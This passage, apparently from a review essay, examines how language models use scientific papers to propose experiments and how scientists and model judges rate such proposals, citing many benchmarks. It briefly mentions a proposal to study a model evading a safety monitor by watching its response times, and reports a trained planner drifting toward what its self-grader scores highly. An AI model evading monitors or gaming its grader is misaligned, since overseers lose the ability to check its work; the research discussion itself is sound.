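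A *Gaussian process* also produces a prediction and an uncertainty, but bases them on how similar a gene is to each gene already tested. Both methods recalculate their predictions after every round, so scrambled results would make those predictions wrong.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that classical methods consistently outperform language models, but their gene results support a narrower claim. Linear UCB beat the Qwen agent on all five datasets, with 93 hits to 33.2 on IL2, but it beat the Llama agent on only three. The Gaussian process did extremely well on IL2 and no better than random choice on the other four. Its scores are identical for both models' gene lists, which is odd because the lists should differ. Claude beat every statistical method on three of the five datasets, although those methods could draw only on the small models' knowledge of genes.

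The statistical methods are still a useful check on whether the results contained anything to learn. On IL2 and IFNG, at least one of them found more than twice as many hits as random choice, so there was a usable pattern, but Claude did not use it on either dataset. On the other three datasets, the statistical methods also performed near random choice, so Claude's insensitivity to the results there is weaker evidence of a failure.

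Gupta and colleagues also combined the approaches. They used a language model's knowledge to choose five promising genes, then used a program to fill the rest of the batch with similar genes. In their tests, this hybrid matched or beat the classical methods.

### Do current agents respond to results?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and choosing 128 genes from a long table of numbers is quite different from working out why an experiment gave a surprising result. The study shows that a system that looks capable can ignore its experimental results, but not that models from 2026 do.

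Anthropic's alignment agents showed signs of responding to their results. For two of the failures, they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it began to score better. Their later methods also tended to score higher than their earlier ones. This is better evidence of learning than a rise in the best score, which would happen with enough attempts even if every method were a random guess.

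Hiding the agents' results from one another lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, but this was again a single run, and each agent could still see its own results. The study also didn't include a run with a scrambled leaderboard, where scores are assigned to the wrong methods. If the agents' later methods improved just as much in such a run, their knowledge of the field, rather than their experiments, would explain the improvement.

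## Telling missing knowledge, weak retrieval and shallow analysis apart

Missing knowledge, weak retrieval and shallow analysis can all lead a model to the same generic proposal. To find the cause, researchers can keep the papers and the request fixed, supply one missing thing at a time, and see which addition changes the proposal.

### One addition at a time

With the three invented papers on reasoning first, the model starts with the full papers and a request for a follow-up experiment. The additions are then:

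1. Background knowledge. A short note explains what reasoning first involves and how researchers measure accuracy. It adds that to find out which of two differences caused an effect, you change one and hold the other constant. Nothing in the note comes from the three papers.
2. The exact passages. The prompt quotes the sentences that give each paper's result, and those that say paper A used one-page leaflets and paper B forty-page contracts.
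3. The tension. The prompt states that papers A and B found opposite effects, that their documents differ in subject and length, and that paper C gives a reason to suspect length.

Suppose three models each write 20 proposals at every stage, and someone counts the proposals that would separate the effect of length from the effect of subject. The numbers are made up.

| Prompt | Model that lacks background | Model that overlooks findings | Model that doesn't connect findings |
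|---|---|---|---|
| Three full papers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus background | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Plus exact passages | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Plus the tension | 16 | 16 | 15 |

All three models start with the same generic proposals, but each model's count makes its large jump at a different stage. A model whose count stayed near 1 even after the last addition would be failing to turn a clear question into a test, which is the other form of shallow analysis.

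The additions can reveal more than intended. Singling out the sentence about forty pages reveals that length matters, and putting the results side by side does part of the model's comparison for it. Adding irrelevant details from the same papers, such as how many questions each team asked, makes the hint less obvious.

Stating the tension is an even bigger hint, because it nearly contains the hypothesis. It is better to begin with "papers A and B found opposite effects" and add the rest only if that fails. If the short version is enough, the model had missed the conflict, whereas a model that needs the full statement could not explain the conflict even after it was pointed out.

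### When two causes combine

A model can both lack background knowledge and overlook findings in the papers. Suppose it writes 1 good proposal out of 20 with the papers alone, 2 with added background, 3 with added passages and 14 with both. Whichever is added second then seems responsible for nearly all the improvement. Adding the passages after the background raises the count from 2 to 14, and adding the background after the passages raises it from 3 to 14.

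One addition alone brings 1 extra good proposal, the other alone brings 2, and both together bring 13. Neither reading is right, because 10 of the 13 depend on having both additions. Researchers can see this only if they test the additions separately as well as in sequence. Three additions give eight combinations, including the one with none.

### Finding results in long papers

There is good evidence that language models, at least those from 2025, have trouble with long papers. *SciTrek* (2025) tested models on numerical questions about full-text scientific articles. Accuracy rose sharply when the models received the relevant information as database tables instead of articles, so the calculations were not the main difficulty. *SciTrek* concluded that the models struggled to extract and keep track of information across long texts.

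A long input can also hurt performance when the relevant information is easy to find. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The drop was similar when the evidence was placed immediately before the question.

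This makes the second addition harder to interpret. If short passages replace the full papers, the model no longer has to search, but it also has much less to read, and either change could improve the proposal. *SciTrek*'s tables may have helped for both reasons. One solution is to test the passages both alone and after the full papers. If they help only when given alone, the length of the input is more likely to be the problem than the search.

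As a remedy, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem. Recitation is also an easy way to diagnose a failure. If a model lists paper B's forty-page contracts and eight-point loss and then suggests more datasets, it has retrieved the finding but failed to use it.

Giving models more text does not fix shallow analysis. Models proposed no more experiments about contradictions when given summaries of full papers than when given abstracts, and web search lowered GPT-5.2's planning score on SCOPE.

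### Choosing papers and combining them

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to score the stages separately. They used a language model to divide each of 1,386 papers from 2024, in 12 disciplines, into a research question, a survey of earlier work, a hypothesis and two or three "inspirations". An inspiration is an earlier paper that supplied an idea the hypothesis needed. For backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, that idea would be the chain rule from calculus.

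The benchmark has three tasks.

- *Finding inspirations.* The model gets the research question and 75 titles and abstracts, and narrows them down to 15 and then 3. Random choice would keep 4% of the true inspirations.
- *Composing a hypothesis.* The model gets the true inspirations, and a judge scores how many of the real hypothesis's key points it recovers.
- *Ranking hypotheses.* The model compares the real hypothesis with each of 15 alternatives, in both orders. Random choice would be right half the time.

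| Model | True inspirations among final 3 | Composition score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.9% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen Plus | 43.4% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 81.0% |

Liu and colleagues call finding inspirations the bottleneck because scores on that step hardly rose in models larger than about 70 billion parameters. But scores for composing hypotheses didn't vary much either, and even the best model recovered little more than half of the key points when given the right papers. The three scores also use different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which step is weakest. A direct test would compare the hypotheses a model builds from the inspirations it selects with those it builds from the true inspirations.

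All of these models are now old. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones, but only on the composing task. Each of its about 17,000 examples contains summaries of two "parent" papers that a later paper combined, and the model has to predict the later paper's main insight. A judge scores the prediction's similarity to the actual insight from 1 to 10.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which the scoring guide defines as roughly the right topic without the central contribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation because the larger models surely know more science, and so is weak retrieval because the models were given the right papers. The remaining explanations are that the models combine the papers poorly, or that the answer key is too narrow, since He-Yueya and colleagues accept that it contains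 only one of many possible ideas.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests the other extreme, in which a model receives everything a paper cites. It covers 643 papers in machine learning and five natural and medical sciences. For each paper, seven models read the titles and abstracts of the earlier works it cites and proposed five hypotheses. Between 3.4% and 15.0% of the hypotheses matched the paper's idea, depending on the model and field.

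The group then had the four best models review one another's hypotheses and revise their own, and a tournament chose five of the 20 hypotheses. The match rate rose to 36.0%, about 2.4 times that of the best single model. Because the models received no further literature, this appears at first to be strong evidence that the original problem was shallow analysis.

However, the share of papers with at least one matching hypothesis rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. Review and selection mostly added matches for papers where a single model had already found the idea, and uncovered few links that a single model had missed. The final hypotheses were also twice as long, and a different panel of models judged them, so part of the rise in matches may not come from better analysis.

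Memory doesn't explain the whole result. On the 236 papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models, the match rate was still 31.1%, compared with 12.4% for the best single model.

### Revealing a study in stages

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) comes closest to supplying one piece of information at a time, although its models predict results and don't design experiments. For each of 45 recent papers from a search on materials, it first gives a model the topic and a research question of under ten words. It then adds the null hypothesis, which states that the treatment makes no difference, and finally the experimental procedure. At each stage, the model predicts the main finding in one sentence.

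GPT-5 divides the prediction and the real finding into separate claims and checks whether they agree, which gives an F1 score.

| Model | Topic and question | Plus null hypothesis | Plus procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Every model did better when given the null hypothesis, but this may not reflect better reasoning. A null hypothesis names what the researchers changed and what they measured, so a model can score well by stating the opposite. The procedure added almost nothing, but it always came last, so its value without the hypothesis is unknown.

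The set of papers is also odd because it includes several review articles, which report no experiments of their own, and its "mechanical materials" group contains a study of patients on mechanical ventilation.

A model may also see the relevant information but trust what it learned in training, and one case bears on this possibility. In a paper comparing two treatments for plant fibres used to reinforce plastic, a natural potash salt worked better than the usual sodium hydroxide. Given the topic and question, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that sodium hydroxide would give greater strength. Given the hypothesis and procedure, it predicted that the two would be about equal. Lew and colleagues say the first answer shows the model was anchored to historical knowledge.

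That is weak evidence of a conflict, because the result was never in the prompt for the model to overrule. GPT-5.4's final prediction ("comparable to or slightly better") was hardly bolder, yet it got full marks. The gene-selection experiment is more convincing, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had results in its prompt and chose genes equally well when those results were scrambled.

In the contract experiment, a model that has read many papers in which reasoning first improves performance might treat paper B's loss as a fluke or misread it as a gain. Quoting the passage might not fix this, but asking the model what paper B found and whether the result is credible would at least show whether the problem is there.

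### Measuring hints in bits

A background note and a stated conflict are hints of very different sizes, and a common unit would help in comparing them. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) provides such a unit, using a version of Twenty Questions.

1. The model under test tries to reach the idea of a hidden paper. It asks a multiple-choice question and gives each possible answer a probability.
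2. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer.
3. If the model under test gave that answer a probability of *p*, it pays −log₂ *p* bits. An answer it thought likely is cheap, and a surprising one is expensive.
4. The questions continue until the model submits an idea that a judge accepts as equivalent to the paper's. If the judge accepts the idea only some of the time, that adds a further cost.

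Suppose a model outputs the question "Why do papers A and B disagree?" and gives the answer "legal language" a probability of 0.5, "length" 0.25 and "something else" 0.25. The guide picks "length", which has a surprisal of 2 bits. If reading paper C would have raised the model's probability for "length" to 0.5, the surprisal would have been 1 bit, so paper C's finding provides one bit of information about this answer.

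The total cost, *K*, also sets a lower limit on the model's chance of reaching the idea alone. If the model answered its own questions at random, using the probabilities it had assigned, it would follow the guide's path and have its idea accepted with probability 2^(−K). Other paths might lead to the same idea, so

P(success without guidance) ≥ E[2^(−K)]

where E is the average over guided runs.

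The hidden ideas came from 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, each the top paper of the day on Hugging Face. To match a paper's central object and mechanism, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, Claude Opus 5 needed 70.4, GPT-6 Astra 71.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 102.4. Seventy bits implies a tiny guaranteed chance of success. But Wen and colleagues point out that this is the chance of reaching one particular idea among a vast number, so a model could have many good ideas and still score badly on any given one.

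The number of bits used for each part of the task shows what the models were missing. Opus 5's 74 successful runs took an average of 72.2 bits, including 11.6 to find the right area of deep learning and 43.7 to find missing keywords. For about a fifth of the keywords, none of the model's suggested phrases was right, and the guide had to confirm the first two letters.

A model that can work out a phrase from two letters must already know the concept, so this is not a case of missing knowledge, though it looks like one. The model lacked a reason to pick that concept over hundreds of others. A literature set could supply such a reason, but the models in this study received no papers. Playing the same game with and without the literature set would measure the papers' contribution as the fall in bits.

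### What training improves

If a model's plans improve after training, the change might show what was wrong before. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, training brought proposals closer to later research, but unevenly. Qwen2.5-14B's scores rose by 5.6 points for hypotheses and 6.4 for methods, but by only 1.1 for experimental details. Llama-3.1-8B's score for experimental details fell by 3.1.

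So the part of a proposal closest to a follow-up experiment improved least. This could be because designing tests is hard to teach, or because the score, as on SCOPE, may penalise a different but suitable dataset.

Training on finished proposals alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's overall score from 63.0 to 65.1. Adding a block of reasoning about the papers before each proposal raised the score to 66.1, and spreading the reasoning through the proposal instead raised it to 69.7. The questions and papers were the same each time, so practice at relating papers probably accounts for some of the gain. But a stronger model wrote the reasoning and may have added knowledge of its own.

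*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained models to plan research towards a stated goal. From each of several thousand published papers, a language model extracted a goal and a rubric of ten things a good plan must include. Qwen3-30B then wrote plans from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the model graded them with the rubric and seven general guidelines. Reinforcement learning rewarded plans that satisfied more of the rubric.

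For 100 goals, machine-learning experts compared the plans a model wrote before training with those it wrote after. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements and more often found it sounder, but they preferred it for feasibility in only 36.4% of cases.

Several results suggest that missing facts were not the main problem. A version of the model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, where medical facts would be of little use. After training on papers about language processing alone, the 4-billion-parameter model in *GIANTS* improved in every field tested and scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 53.4 bits to find the general direction of 40 papers, compared with 100.6 for GLM 5.2, although both come from the same pretrained model. Later training can add facts, but it mostly changes how a model uses the facts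 it already has.

The gains are much weaker evidence about retrieval and analysis. The planner in the rubric study was given no papers, and the models in *GIANTS* were given only two short summaries, so neither had to find anything in a long text. A model can also learn to write what its grader scores highly. After about 120 training steps, the scores Qwen3-30B received from a copy of itself kept rising while those from Claude 4 Sonnet began to diverge, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

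Repeating the additions before and after training would be more informative. If the untrained model designs the contract experiment only after someone points out the conflict, and the trained model designs it from the full papers without that hint, training has improved the model's ability to relate findings.

### A prompt that never asked

A simpler explanation for a generic proposal is that the request was generic. "Test on more models and datasets" satisfies the request "Suggest a follow-up experiment". The model may know the field, have found the results and be able to relate them, but nobody asked it to. The instructions in the masked-paper study and *rTaste* may have held models back in a similar way. Researchers call this *under-elicitation*, and Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may partly have been "eliciting" an ability the model already had.

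Under-elicitation is easy to test for, so it makes sense to do that before adding anything else. The papers stay the same and only the request changes, for example to "Look for results that disagree, and propose an experiment that would show why." If the number of good proposals rises from 1 to 15 out of 20, none of the other three causes was the main problem.

Small changes to a request can matter even for the strongest models. Wen and colleagues noticed that GPT models asked for a single idea tended to repeat known facts and explore few alternatives. When they asked GPT-6 Astra for eight distinct ideas instead, the median number of bits needed to find a paper's general direction fell from 63.7 to 53.1. The number needed to find its central mechanism hardly changed (75.3 and 74.9 bits), so asking for eight ideas broadened the search without making the ideas more exact. Raising a model's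 reasoning effort is less dependable. When Opus 5's effort was raised from high to maximum, the median number of bits it needed increased from 45.0 to 54.6.

Asking a model to look for disagreement implies that there is some. The control is to send the same request with papers that don't conflict, for instance by editing paper B so that reasoning first also helped on contracts. If the model still reports a disagreement, it is responding to the request, and its success with the original papers would count for much less.

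## Whether scientists and model judges can recognise a useful proposal

To find out why a model's proposals are poor, researchers have to count the good ones, which requires a judge who can recognise them. Scientists in the field are the obvious choice, but models cost much less and have judged most of the proposals described so far. The models' verdicts are useful only if they match those of scientists, who often disagree with one another.

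### Asking authors about their own research questions

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that models had written about the puzzles in the researchers' own papers. The group collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted before a journal publishes them. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The group left out the main archive for computing and mathematics because models often train on it and its papers seldom test hypotheses.

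OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's puzzle, some factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. A program then discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too similar to those hypotheses. 26 models proposed hypotheses from the remaining puzzles and backgrounds, and each author received the five that differed most from one another. Because these hypotheses address the paper's original question rather than its results, they resemble alternatives to the authors' ideas more than follow-up experiments.

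Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. After passing a test on the instructions, they scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on four scales:

- *novelty*, meaning how much it adds to the puzzle and background
- *feasibility*, meaning whether a concrete experiment could test it
- *probability*, meaning how likely it is to be true
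- *willingness to pursue* it in a future paper

Respondents resembled the other invited scientists in career length, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI, but they may have differed in their opinion of AI. That could matter because everyone knew that models had written the hypotheses.

### What the authors wanted to pursue

Authors preferred hypotheses that they thought were probably true. When an author rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, they rated their willingness to pursue it 0.31 points higher. An extra point for feasibility added only 0.13 points, and one for novelty added 0.12.

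This preference is a poor guide to which experiment would be most informative. If everyone already expects the eight-point loss to disappear on single pages, they will learn little from the contract experiment. They will learn more if length and legal language both seem plausible causes of the loss.

Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. A 0.1 increase in embedding similarity was associated with a 0.13-point increase in willingness, about the same as an extra point for novelty. Authors rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and probable, but less novel. This preference may be bias, though authors are also likely to have the right data, equipment and skills for work like their own. Either way, willingness partly measures how well a proposal suits one laboratory.

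Other differences were small. The most cited scientists in a field were about 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, although they rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability no lower. Willingness was highest in medicine, about 0.23 points above social science, which had the lowest ratings for all three qualities. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields with many competing theories, but scientists in different fields may simply use the scales differently.

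### Hypotheses that predict no effect

In 0.8% of the papers, the authors proposed a null hypothesis, such as that reasoning first makes no difference on single pages. Every model did so less often, including two systems that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Models still proposed them less often than the authors when given the paper's introduction instead of a short summary.

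The gap between models and people in proposing null hypotheses is consistent, but people rarely propose them either. The classifier that identified null hypotheses had an error rate of about 0.5% in cross-validation, which is not negligible when the human rate is 0.8%, although the same classifier labelled both groups. A proposal can also name "no difference" as the result that would falsify it without predicting that result, so models that rarely propose null hypotheses may still design experiments that could prove their hypotheses wrong.

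Models that did not reason before answering also tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses, and the group found no significant difference in diversity between these and the authors' own.

### Model judges and the authors' ratings

Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scales as the authors. On novelty, feasibility and probability, the correlation between the models' ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35. The models scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, while the authors often gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

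The models did better when they compared two hypotheses directly. The table shows how often each judge preferred the hypothesis that the author had rated higher. The last two rows are for a *reward model*, which is trained to predict people's preferences.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, with web search | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 56% | 60% |
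| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The judge with web search was 6 to 8 percentage points ahead of the other two models on novelty, but only 1 to 3 points ahead on feasibility and probability. Search should help most with novelty, because judging novelty requires knowing what others have published. But the three judges are different models, so search may not fully explain the gap. The judges' preferences shifted when the group rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

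The reward model started as Qwen3-14B. Training taught it to give a higher score to the hypothesis that an author preferred, using the loss

L = −ln σ(Δ − λm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here Δ is the reward model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other one, *m* is the difference between the author's two ratings, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an author rated two hypotheses 8 and 5, so *m* is 3. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69, when Δ is 0.3, and falls to 0.31 when Δ is 1.3. A larger difference in the author's ratings therefore pushes the model's scores further apart.

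Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models agree with authors more often than independent conference reviewers agree with one another (61% of the time). But a judge can exceed that figure without having better judgement than a reviewer. Suppose that in every pair of proposals, 73% of reviewers prefer the same one. Two random reviewers then agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while a judge that always picks the more popular proposal matches a random reviewer 73% of the time. When reviewers agree 61% of the time, no judge can match them more than 73% of the time.

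The comparison has other weaknesses. The reviewers assessed finished papers, many of them in computer science. A general version of the reward model fell below 61% for feasibility in biology and chemistry. The reward model's prompt also included the author's own hypotheses. Authors rate ideas similar to their own as more probable but less novel, so the model could get many pairs right by measuring similarity.

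### Filtering for clear preferences

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied the choice between complete research proposals, which an automated safety laboratory would face. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals from summaries of AI safety papers and 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether a model becomes better at evading a safety monitor when it can observe the monitor's behaviour, such as its response times.

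Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers first worked alone, scoring the three proposals and stating their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

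| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only when researchers were strongly confident, and that result is based on just 65 comparisons. Discussion may also lead one pair of researchers to agree on a view that the other pair doesn't share.

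Baig and colleagues then kept only the comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because without that limit one proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well people would do on these pairs, the group sampled scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference served as the label. Those scores matched that person's preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

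The filters make the labels more reliable by removing the close calls. A laboratory would still have to decide those cases, and the 53% agreement before filtering suggests that one expert's opinion would be little help.

### Choosing the proposal that answers the question

Claude Fable 5 did best of the models Baig and colleagues tested, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

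Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. More capable models evidently do not always agree more with these researchers, although 92 pairs are too few to rank the models.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On the same-question pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the group removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

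A judge of follow-up experiments could make the same mistake and favour a generic proposal because it answers the request directly.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter made the same objection about the models, which wrote little reasoning and had no web search.

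Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or clearer writing could fix many of these disagreements. An experiment might settle the 23% that were about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise, but not the 21% that were about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

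### Agreement is lowest on feasibility

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected a much larger set of expert preferences. For each of 2,191 computer-science papers, models and research agents were given only the titles and abstracts of the works that paper cited, with no ability to search further, and proposed a new method. 105 researchers made more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons of proposals in their own areas, without knowing which system had written them.

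| Quality | Agreement between experts | Range for 14 model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 56.8% | 59.5–72.6% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 60.0–68.5% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 54.9–64.6% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 56.3–65.7% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 58.8–69.3% |

The experts and most of the model judges had the most trouble with feasibility. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but the experts agreed with one another no more often than the models agreed with them. The two columns probably aren't directly comparable. If experts agree with one another 56.8% of the time, the same reasoning as for the reward model puts the highest score any judge could reach at about 68%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.6%. The columns may differ in how they count ties, and the expert figures cover only the pairs that several people judged.

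Detail strongly influenced the experts. Across the systems, overall ratings correlated especially closely with ratings for specificity, and the lowest-ranked systems often wrote short outlines without exact definitions. When two systems were about equally strong, experts chose the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Detail helps a reader check an experiment, but a model can also add a lot of detail to a generic proposal.

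A proposal's similarity to the paper that researchers later wrote had almost no correlation (−0.04) with experts' rating of the system that produced it. So a proposal that does well by one standard may do badly by the other.

### Approving unsound experiments

A judge that picks the better of two proposals may still approve both when neither is worth running. Ho and colleagues tested for this with SoundnessBench, a set of proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. Ho and colleagues then labelled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, based on the soundness scores reviewers had given the full papers.

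One of the unsound proposals is to replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute-value function, test the change only on MNIST (a simple collection of handwritten digits), and judge the generated images by eye.

| Instruction to the judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless the evidence of rigour is clear | 36.2% | 19.9% |

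The stricter instruction made the 12 models, on average, reject far more proposals from both groups but did not make them better at telling the groups apart. The average gap between the approval rates was 17.8 percentage points with the standard instruction and 16.3 with the strict one. GPT-5.4, which best distinguished the two groups under the standard instruction, rejected every proposal under the strict one.

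Retrieving earlier work did not stop ScholarEval, an evaluator, from approving unsound proposals. It approved nearly everything at its lower thresholds, and at a stricter threshold it still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals in the subset that Ho and colleagues examined.

GPT-5.4 detected severe flaws easily. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when the group changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis. The model was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. The contract experiment changes the length of the text and the amount of searching at the same time, which is a flaw of the subtler kind.

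The reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models were not given. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, one researcher per proposal. Models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the results in the full papers don't explain the models' leniency.

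But the researchers and the conference reviewers often disagreed. Going by the published percentages, the researchers rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had scored as sound, but approved only 17 of the 208 scored as unsound. The complete papers may have included details or results that resolved a reader's doubts. The extraction may also have left out parts of the plan, and another researcher might have reached a different verdict.

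### Ratings before and after an experiment

Two earlier studies measured how much opinions of an idea change once it has been carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 language-processing researchers write ideas. Then 79 researchers reviewed these alongside ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's ideas higher for novelty (5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas) and slightly lower for feasibility.

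For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 others to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which reviewers again judged without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

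Random assignment makes this strong evidence, because nobody could choose to work on the ideas they already liked. The study is small and the model is old, so current models might do better. But the reviewers' first impressions were biased as well as noisy, since they favoured the model's ideas in a way the finished projects did not support.

Model judges may have a similar bias. In the survey of preprint authors, two of the model judges rated model hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The scores were 7.30 against 6.20 from DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't tell from the survey whether these judges were wrong, because the authors rated only the model hypotheses.

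### What a reader can judge from the text

A reader can judge some properties of a proposal from its text, especially with the papers at hand, but others depend on what happens when someone runs the experiment.

| Property | What a reader can judge beforehand | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Whether the proposal reports the papers' findings correctly and builds on them | Whether the model would have proposed it without those papers |
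| New | Whether a search finds the same experiment | Whether someone has done it without publishing |
| Sound | Whether the comparison, controls and measurement fit the hypothesis | Whether noise, faulty code or an unexpected cause spoils the result |
| Feasible | Whether the data exist and the budget is realistic | Whether the method works in practice |
| Likely to be true | How well the hypothesis fits earlier findings | Whether the result supports it |
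| Valuable | Whether different results would lead to different conclusions | Whether the actual result changes what people believe or do |

Running the experiment does little to settle the first two rows. For the other four, a result can overturn a reasonable first opinion.

A careful reader of the contract experiment could check that papers B and C report what the proposal says they do. The reader could also ask for a third version that keeps the full contract but marks the page containing the answer, which would separate the effect of length from the effect of searching. No one will know whether the eight-point loss shrinks in either version until someone runs the test.

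## How to build a test of literature use

Judging a proposed experiment, or even running it, doesn't show whether the model needed the papers to propose it. The table compares the main test designs, including whether researchers removed or changed what the model read.

| Study | What the model received | What counted as success | Papers removed or changed? | Proposals run? | Compared with people? |
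|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Tracing the Influence* | A topic, with or without eight abstracts | Varied and well-rated ideas | Yes, whole sets and single papers | No | No |
| Tang and Yang | Five abstracts | Breadth, distance from the papers and likely impact | No | No | Yes, with later papers |
| Masked-paper study, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* | One paper's main finding | Matching the hidden experiments | Only by restoring one claim | No | No |
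| Wang and colleagues, Lit2Test | Four abstracts and an open question | Winning paired comparisons | No | No | No |
| Kanke, *rTaste* | One full paper, its code and a search tool | Sound, valuable and new experiments | No | Yes, all | No |
| Bao and colleagues | A puzzle and some background | Ratings by the paper's author | No | No | Partly |
| Co-Scientist and Robin | A research goal and literature search | An effect in cells | No | A selection | In one test |
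| Anthropic's alignment agents | A literature survey, web search and earlier results | Better benchmark scores | Yes, the survey | Yes, all | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Results of earlier rounds | Finding influential genes | Yes, scrambled results | Looked up in existing data | No |

Of these designs, only the comparison of literature sets, Anthropic's study and the gene experiment can show whether a model depended on what it read. Tang and Yang's design instead shows how model ideas differ from researchers' work, and the masked-paper study shows how well models predict researchers' choices. Lit2Test shows which model writes the clearer test, and *rTaste* shows how the experiments turn out.

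Anthropic's study has a yes in each of the last three columns, but its agents had benchmark scores to improve and didn't need to find a research question.

### A protocol in seven steps

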